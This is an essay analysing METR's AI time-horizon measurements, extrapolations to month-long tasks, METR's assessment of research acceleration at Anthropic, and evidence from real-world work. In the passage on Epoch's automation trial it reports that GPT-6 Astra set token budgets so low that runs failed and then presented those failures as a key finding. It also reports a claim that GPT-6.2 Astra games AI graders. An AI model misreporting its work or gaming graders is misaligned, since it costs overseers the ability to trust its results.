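*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses human reliability as the standard instead of a fixed 50% success rate. It fits logistic curves to the agent's attempts and to METR's human attempts, and defines the horizon as the task length at which the two curves cross. The agent is more reliable than the people were on tasks shorter than this. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

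Much of that speed may come from the algebra. Using A for the agent and H for humans, the curves cross where

log₂ *t* = (α_A − α_H)/(β_A − β_H)

As the two slopes become more alike, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon grows without limit. In the following invented example, the human curve has an α of 1.95 and a β of 0.30, which gives people a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, about what METR measured for its contractors. The agent's α stays at 4 while its slope becomes gentler:

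| Agent's slope (β) | 50% horizon | Length at which the curves cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 0.45 | 7.9 hours | 217 hours |
| 0.35 | 46 hours | More than 4 million years |

From the first row to the second, the 50% horizon triples, while the task length at which the curves cross becomes 44 times longer. If the agent's slope fell below 0.30, the curves would cross only at lengths of about half a second or less, and the agent would beat people on every longer task. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a discussion of this measure, has a real example of the problem in its title, a horizon of over 800,000 years.

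The measure depends just as strongly on how well the human contractors perform. If better-motivated contractors had a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.30, their 50% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.7 hours, and the crossing point for the agent in the second row would fall from 217 hours to 20 hours. METR doubts that its contractors' failures reflect their ability, so an error of this size is quite possible.

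The measure's author concedes in the discussion that the horizons are quite sensitive to the baselines, but adds that a stronger baseline only delays the estimated date of human-level reliability from early to late 2026. The author's main lesson is that trends at a fixed success rate should not be treated as a direct measure of progress towards human level, which holds even if the 1.9-month figure is wrong. To compare an agent with people on day-long tasks, researchers need to know how often people succeed when they are really trying, and METR's data cannot yet show this reliably.

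### Horizons outside software

METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its clearest example is screen use, where horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons in both fields double every four months, screen use is 21 to 27 months behind software. If they double every seven months, as in the longer series, it is three to four years behind. If the gap has not changed, an agent with a software horizon of 12 hours would have a screen-use horizon of 7 to 18 minutes.

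There are signs that agents' time horizon on screen tasks is now longer than 18 minutes. OSWorld 2.0's desktop tasks have a median human time of 1.6 hours, and OpenAI reports a score of 53.8% for GPT-6.1 Terra on the later OSWorld 2.1. If the two versions have tasks of similar length, that score seems too high for an 18-minute horizon. But the score includes partial credit, so it is not a success rate, and a set of mostly long tasks provides little evidence of the task length at which success rates fall. Estimating the current horizon would require fitting a curve to how often agents fully complete both short and long screen tasks.

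In some fields a time horizon may not make sense. When METR tried the method on video understanding, human time was only weakly related to whether an AI system succeeded. A person may need an hour to watch a film and answer an easy question about it, while a ten-second clip can contain something very hard to spot. The slope β is then close to zero, and because the formula divides by β, the horizon becomes extremely unstable. With a β of 0.05, raising the success rate at the horizon from 50% to 60% would multiply the horizon by about 275. With Opus 4.5's slope on software tasks, the same change would double the horizon.

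Fithian cites a study by Mertens and colleagues (2026) that also found human time to be a weak predictor of success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Researchers should therefore check that longer tasks are harder for agents in a field such as bookkeeping or travel booking before estimating a time horizon for it. If they aren't, a plain success rate for each kind of task is more useful.

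The speed of progress may also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A fourth test, WeirdML V2, showed no comparable acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with any confidence. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

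## Extrapolating the trend in task length

Anyone who expects METR's trend to continue can turn it into a date. If *H* is the best current horizon, *L* the task length of interest and *d* the doubling time in months, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂(*L*/*H*)

The usual target is a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because new employees often start to be useful after about a month. An agent with that horizon might also be able to learn the background knowledge that a particular employer's work requires.

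METR's older suite could measure horizons up to about 16 hours. A horizon of one working month is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, 14 months if it doubles every four months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven, the figure from METR's first paper.

### What changes the answer most

The table gives the months until agents reach a 167-hour horizon from several starting points.

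| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 3.4 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| 8 hours, 50% success | 4.4 | 16 | 18 | 31 |
| 40 hours, 50% success | 2.1 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| 1.5 hours, 80% success | 6.8 | 24 | 27 | 48 |

The third row starts from GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026 with a horizon of one work week. The horizon would reach one month in spring 2027 at the two faster rates and in November 2027 at the slowest.

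The last row gives the waits for 80% success instead of 50%. They are twice as long, assuming that the 80% horizon is about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.5. If it were a fifth as long, which was typical in 2025, the waits would be 21, 23 and 40 months. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the January 2026 revision, suggest that users need the higher success rate when failures have serious consequences or are hard to notice.

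The period used to fit the trend matters about as much. From a starting horizon of 16 hours, METR's January trend gives a wait of 10 months when fitted to models since 2024, 15 months for models since 2023, and 22 months for models since 2019. Halving the starting horizon has a smaller effect because it adds only one doubling.

The starting horizon mattered even less relative to the doubling time in 2025, when the target was further away. Kwa and colleagues started from o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and needed about eight doublings to reach the target. Doubling the doubling time delayed their projected date by 4.8 years, while halving the starting horizon delayed it by only 0.6 years. The ratio of the first delay to the second always equals the number of doublings left, which is only about two when starting from 40 hours.

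Errors in the latest horizon therefore matter more than they used to, relative to errors in the doubling time, and the latest horizons are also the least certain. With a doubling time of four months, agents would reach a month-long horizon 20 months after the release of Opus 4.6 if its true horizon was at the bottom of its interval (5 hours), but five months after if it was at the top (66 hours).

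All these dates are for tasks like METR's. Naam's evidence from AI companies suggests that horizons on real work are much shorter.

### Steady, faster or slower growth

Kwa and colleagues based their main projection on a steady exponential. The growth rate from 2023 to 2025, measured without the shortest tasks, was within 11% of the rate from 2019 to 2025, and the trend was similar on messier tasks. They expected limits on computing power to slow growth somewhat, but thought companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. In METR's later figures, the doubling time since 2024 is less than half the doubling time since 2019, which weakens the case for a single steady rate.

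If an AI system ever matches experts at everything, time horizons will have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Such a system could complete tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. This argument doesn't show when such a system will exist, or whether one ever will.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that growth in task length might speed up soon because very long tasks may add little new difficulty. Debugging one failing test can take an hour, and several people can't usefully share the work because each step depends on the last. A month-long software project is easier to divide, since one programmer can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory panel. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that consistently complete 80-hour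 tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others.

Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. The agents would also have to be very reliable. If a month's work is divided into four week-long tasks, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each task will complete all four only 6% of the time, while an agent with a 95% chance will do so 81% of the time. Repeating failed tasks would help, but only if a person or another agent can tell that they failed.

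The shape of the curve matters more for distant targets. Suppose each doubling takes *g* times as long as the one before. Then *N* doublings take

*d*(1 − *g*ᴺ)/(1 − *g*)

months, where *d* is now the length of the first doubling. If *g* is below 1, growth is speeding up. Starting from 16 hours, with a first doubling of four months, the waits are:

| Target | *g* = 0.9 | Steady growth | *g* = 1.1 |
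|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 12 months | 14 months | 15 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 21 months | 28 months | 38 months |

The three curves differ by only three months for month-long tasks, but by 17 months for year-long ones. With *g* at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. A few noisy horizon measurements are unlikely to show which curve agents are following.

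*METR Time Horizons* gives reasons to expect the trend to slow. It attributes much of the recent growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used a small share of their computing power, but the author expected the rapid expansion to last little more than another year. Total computing power can't keep growing at the recent pace either, because after 2030 that would cost trillions of dollars. Ord instead explains the recent growth by companies letting models use more computing power on each task, which cost would also limit.

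Kwa and colleagues said that training models to act as agents might have been a one-time boost, but they thought it more likely to speed up the trend.

*METR Time Horizons* guesses that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, and sketches a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. The horizons do not show this yet. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February would have become 24 hours by September, well short of GPT-6 Astra's work week, although the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to be consistent with seven-month doublings. One commenter saw a slowdown in the 80% horizons, whose growth seemed to return to its earlier rate after o3. Another took this as a sign that noise had inflated the recent 50% horizons.

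A slowdown would delay year-long tasks more than month-long ones. If the doubling time had changed from four months to seven immediately after GPT-6 Astra, agents would reach month-long tasks in November 2027 instead of spring 2027, and year-long tasks at the end of 2029 instead of summer 2028.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Kwa and colleagues predicted in 2025 that AI systems would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons have now reached that range, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tests whether research has sped up. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 staff.

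The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi quotes METR's overall conclusion that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

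METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

The estimate depends partly on Anthropic's unreleased models. thezvi points out that the public models' scores could also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with growth at the old rate before and after. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

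Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR finds such answers hard to interpret.

In July, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He based this on the amount of code Anthropic's staff were merging per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021–2024. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. Even an accurate productivity figure would not be enough to work out how fast AI is progressing, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster coding doesn't supply more of it.

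Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though its assessment changed several times as it received more information.

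METR also depends on AI companies for access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment from the companies, but they let it use their models for free. Even so, METR's findings were not all favorable to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

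A benchmark index doesn't measure time horizons, but if horizons sped up as much as the index, their doubling time would fall from four months to about two, and going from 16 to 167 hours would take seven months instead of 14. The 3.6-month doubling time from the same month shows no such speedup. That may be because Anthropic's newest models are unreleased, or because a trend fitted over several years responds slowly to a recent speedup.

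The acceleration could also compound if faster research produces better AI researchers. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. She did not work on the study or see the unredacted report.

The time needed for future progress depends heavily on the rate of compounding. Suppose Anthropic starts at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles each time it makes what used to be a year's progress. The first such "year" takes six months, the next takes three, and so on, so any amount of progress takes less than 12 months. If the pace starts at the same level but rises by only 20% each time, the limit is three years. Both examples are simplified and assume that no bottleneck ever appears.

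### How earlier forecasts have done

Using the whole trend since 2019, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI agents would first reach a month-long horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, with a central estimate of late 2029. Using only the 2024–2025 trend, they gave a 50% chance that this would happen in 2027 or early 2028, but they had less confidence in this forecast because it used data from six models.

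Neither date has passed, but the latest results can be compared with both trends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. If the horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 6 hours by September 2026. The faster trend, which METR had put at one doubling every three to five months, would have given between 13 and 75 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is within that range and more than six times what the slower trend predicted. The newer suite has different tasks, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

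On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.5 then had the longest horizon, at about five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median higher in case growth had sped up.

Opus 4.6 came out the next month with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, but she noted that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. In March she revised her guess to more than 100 hours.

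Her January median was too low, since GPT-6 Astra reached about her 80th percentile with nearly four months to spare. The March revision may be too high, because going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the reported rate, so the trend would reach 100 hours early in 2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, asked a panel to forecast 80% horizons. Agents had nearly reached the panel's forecasts by May 2026.

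In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thought it unlikely that agents would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. He could still be right. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is between a tenth and a fifth of its 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would have to double every 2.9 to 3.6 months to reach a month by then. His forecast for the speed of research has been less accurate. thezvi reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

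### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Its forecasting model starts from an *automated coder*, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The researchers choose the time horizon such a system would need, then use METR's data to estimate how much *effective compute* (training computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) that horizon requires. Finally, they forecast when a company will have that much, allowing for AI's help with research along the way.

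The forecast date depends heavily on the horizon forecasters choose. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, shortened its estimate of the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. The shorter horizon alone removes 1.6 doublings, or six to seven months. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

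The assumed shape of the trend matters even more. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a researcher presents a model with eight parameters and objects that one of the 33 parameters in another model can move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter works much like *g* above, because it controls whether each doubling becomes easier or harder.

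By August, the AI Futures Project was also looking at how much AI speeds up workers and how much AI companies earn. Revenue can be a misleading measure of acceleration. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the combined rate would rise as Anthropic's share grew, even if neither company's growth rate increased.

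The biggest revision came five days after METR's study. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. They base this on the twofold speedup METR reported and its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

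They now all expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. They used six methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI systems' "research taste", or judgement about what to try | July or September 2027 |
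| Extend workers' self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Apply Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |

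None of the first five methods extrapolates the time-horizon trend, so this revision would hold even if the latest horizons were badly wrong. But the methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. The earliest date is also sensitive to recent history. When Lifland and colleagues added a requirement that the speedup be 1.2 in May, the full model predicted a later arrival. They published quickly, warned of possible errors, and could not determine why their earlier model had been so far off.

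The project has previously erred in the other direction. When it compared *AI 2027* with actual events, it judged that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts objected that this average relied mostly on measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speedup from AI was only 17% of the prediction. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. On the new estimate, the research speedup is also ahead of the scenario, by five months.

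thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The AI Futures dates also assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to do so in September, while METR's researchers were still studying his company.

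## From task length to automated work

A forecast that agents will complete month-long tasks in 2027 is easily mistaken for a forecast that they will take over month-long jobs. According to The Star, some chief executives have already changed strategy radically because AI might eventually replace whole departments. But when Kwa and colleagues published the first time horizons in March 2025, they wrote that AI systems could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as assisting an executive remotely, and that the real-world effect of rising capabilities was unclear.

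The inference from task length to automation has three steps:

1. Agents can complete tasks that take a skilled person up to *X* hours.
2. A job consists of tasks no longer than *X* hours.
3. Agents can therefore do the job.

A bookkeeper who closes a company's accounts each month might do about 40 tasks, none longer than two hours, such as matching payments to invoices, asking colleagues for missing receipts and deciding how to record an unusual expense. An agent with a two-hour time horizon could do all of this work only if it is right often enough, knows what the bookkeeper has learned about the company, can settle questions that no written rule covers, and can get what it needs from other people. Someone also has to be able to check its work without much effort. The time horizon is partial evidence of how often the agent is right, and very little evidence about the other conditions.

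### Reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is "a low bar" and that nobody has data on the task lengths at which agents succeed 95% or 99% of the time. He has a strong case for work like the bookkeeper's. If an agent gets each of the 40 tasks right 95% of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it will close the accounts without a mistake in about one month in eight. At 99%, it will do so in about two months in three.

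METR's tests have too few very short tasks to support a 99% horizon. The 50% horizon is the point on the curve that can be estimated most precisely from the data, and METR doesn't offer it as a standard for employing anyone. People also fail, and METR's own contractors succeeded in little more than half of their attempts at the longer tasks. But none of this helps the company whose accounts are wrong, so Marcus's objection still applies to anyone who reads a 50% horizon as the length of job an agent can take over.

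Some newer tests measure consistency directly. AA-AnalystAgent uses questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That would mean a success rate of about 91% on each attempt if every question were equally hard and the failures were pure chance, but only 62.5% if the agent always got the same questions right and the same ones wrong. An employer can catch random errors by running the agent several times and comparing the answers, but this would miss errors that the agent repeats every time.

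### Assignments inside AI companies

People who delegate work often leave out things that a colleague would know and sometimes ask for the wrong thing. Tests built from self-contained tasks remove most of this difficulty, so the assignments that AI company researchers give their own agents are valuable evidence. In an update on 18 November 2026, OpenAI reported that agents' estimated success rate on such assignments rose from 13% in March to 35% in October for tasks of four to eight hours, and doubled to 46% for tasks of two to four hours. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on employees' assignments than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and more verifiable.

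Success varied widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures for specific tasks with three broader categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, so the rows may overlap.

| Kind of work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
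| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

A researcher who does all of these tasks cannot hand over the whole job just because an agent is good at monitoring. Handing over the monitoring still frees some hours for the serving code.

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). This could bias the trend either way. As researchers learn what agents do well, they will delegate more of it, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same. But they may also come to trust their agents with harder work, which lowers the rate.

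Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses the companies' figures to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He has already adjusted the OpenAI estimate for flawed requests and faults in the agents' tools. He compares these estimates with METR-style horizons that he predicts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each doubling of the 80% horizon has come with a gain of about five points. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

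Part of the 33-fold gap comes from the prediction. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart, in the version Naam shows, is four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. METR's choice of whom to time probably explains more of the gap. It times people who are new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. Dividing 33 by ten leaves a 3.3-fold gap. That is 1.7 doublings, or about seven months if horizons double every four months. Even the full 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or 20 months at that rate.

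A gap that keeps growing would be more serious, and Naam says it is. At 80% success, he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The calculation places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and draws METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month:

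| Horizon on OpenAI's assignments | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 min | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

At 50% success, the horizon on real assignments grew almost as fast as the one on METR's tasks, but at 80% it barely moved, so Naam's claim about slow growth depends heavily on the success rate he chose. The 80% row is also much less certain, because it extrapolates the curve down to a quarter of an hour from tasks that all take at least two hours. Success rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and limited the growth of the 80% horizon. Naam had more detailed monthly figures, though OpenAI changed its method between its September and November posts. Success rates on OpenAI's 10-to-30-minute assignments would be better evidence than either calculation.

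The level of the 50% horizon is harder to explain away. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours, is 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table. Some of the gap probably comes from the work itself. Unfamiliarity with a project could explain all of it only if it slowed people as much on long tasks as it did on small repairs in the most extreme of METR's comparisons between contractors and maintainers.

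Naam's figures cover AI research at two companies. He leaves out Anthropic because it has not published comparable data. The figures are still the closest thing available to a time horizon on real work.

### Judgment

Newsroom America points out that reinforcement learning, which has driven gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful in November, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably, a design can clear the bar without being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

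Epoch AI found similar failures when it tried to automate its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other AI models. Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have passed this work.

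In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow but produced a chart with too much information, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required picking up a pattern or making a judgment.

Newer models have not clearly fixed this. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wants. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which could make its test scores a poor guide to its usefulness. This is one writer's summary of mostly negative reactions in the days after the release, so it is weaker evidence than a graded test.

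OpenAI's interviews with its researchers suggest that models are starting to contribute ideas as well as labour. Infobae reports that researchers working on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. Some working on the same stage of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was theirs but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These accounts depend on memory, and people may misjudge how much a tool helped them. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

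### Checking the work

A change to a program can pass every automatic test and still be badly written, hard to maintain or out of keeping with the rest of the project. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that passed the tests on SWE-bench, the set of repairs to public software. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, on emptysqua.re, cites this result as a caution about time horizons.

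The effect on a horizon could be very large. Suppose maintainers reject half of the passing changes at every task length. An agent would then have to pass the tests every time to produce acceptable work half the time. If it passed less often at every length, it would have no 50% horizon for acceptable work. Maintainers probably reject a smaller share of trivial repairs than of complicated ones, in which case the horizon would exist but be much shorter than the one based on automatic tests.

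A rejected change can still be useful, because an agent can revise it and try again, as human contributors do when maintainers send back their work. Each new attempt takes more of the maintainer's time, sometimes a lot, because agents' mistakes are not always visible. TechRadar reports that assignments at OpenAI can look complete but contain errors that take people substantial work to correct, so the agents often need close supervision. If the bookkeeper has to check every entry against the invoices, the agent saves little more than the time it would have taken to type them.

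### Waiting for other people

A job can also include waiting time that an agent cannot remove by working faster. Suppose closing a company's accounts takes five days, with two days of work that an agent could do and three days of waiting for receipts and approvals. An agent that works ten times as fast as the bookkeeper would reduce the total to 3.2 days, making the whole job about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the agent finished its part instantly, the job would still take three days, a speedup of about 1.7 times.

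AI research has similar limits. In September, OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than the use of its agents, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People there still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists their research rather than contributing fully autonomously, but METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

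Yet METR attributed most of the twofold acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If that is right, agents can greatly speed up a whole organisation while its staff still direct nearly everything, long before the agents can take over a complete job. METR's estimate comes mostly from tasks whose results are easy to verify, and METR acknowledges that the estimate may exaggerate the real improvement.

### How hard the tests of professional work are

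Tests that require work of professional quality give much lower scores than METR's chart might lead a reader to expect. In Epoch AI's October trial, the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for an employee. Epoch AI would automate a task only if a model met all of them. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way to that point, because they may have met the easier requirements. If a person had submitted any of this work, it would have been sent back for revision or rejected. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the next trial met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

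The research firm SemiAnalysis set an even harder test. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scored 12% on assignments from eleven fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. Almost every model scored zero in both finance and law. In one finance assignment, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The model has to find the facts it needs among about 2,000 files, as a junior associate would. GDPval supplies everything in the request, which may be one reason models do so much better on it.

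Under30CEO gives a default time limit of eight hours per assignment, which is how long the agent may run. METR's scale measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, so nobody can place the 12% on it without knowing how long people would need for the same assignments.

The 12% is a poor estimate of how much professional work agents can do. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models rarely solve, and they describe the expertise needed to keep success below 20% for the right reasons. They also chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The average weights all eleven fields equally, so if the best model scored zero in finance and law, it averaged 14.7% in the other nine. Safety filters also stopped some models on some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), so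 part of the shortfall reflects what companies allow their models to do.

Scores on such tests can rise quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8, so even Fable 5 fell short on about five projects in six. The newer models ran in better harnesses, which may account for part of the sixfold gain since the index came out.

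OpenAI claims smaller gains for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK reports a rise of 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, and 6.2 points on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal follow-up to GDPval. OpenAI says the new model passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on a legal test in which work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, gets no credit. But each legal assignment comes with a detailed brief, and the figures are OpenAI's own.

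Epoch AI's test can also hide progress. Its researchers removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. When researchers drop the tasks that agents have mastered, the average score stays low even as agents automate more work.

Hong and colleagues think this is how automation will usually happen. Until a model meets the required standard on a task, someone still has to find and fix its mistakes, even as it improves. Once it meets the standard, people hand over the task. This would explain why the economic effects of AI have lagged behind its benchmark scores, and it implies that those effects could grow quickly if models are just below the standard on many tasks. The number of such tasks is unknown and can't be inferred from an average of 65%.

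### Whether fast agents save people time

For years the usual evidence against large savings was METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown is now a historical result, because the trial tested early-2025 tools with a small group of developers working on projects they knew well. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant today, because companies still rely on staff estimates of how much time AI saves.

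By February 2026 METR was saying that AI speeds developers up, and its *February 2026 progress report* includes new data on the size of the effect. Trials that measure this effect are becoming harder to run well because participants must do some of their work without AI. Developers who depend on agents may refuse to take part, or may withhold the tasks they would least like to do by hand. Either choice would exclude work on which AI saves a lot of time and make the average saving look too small.

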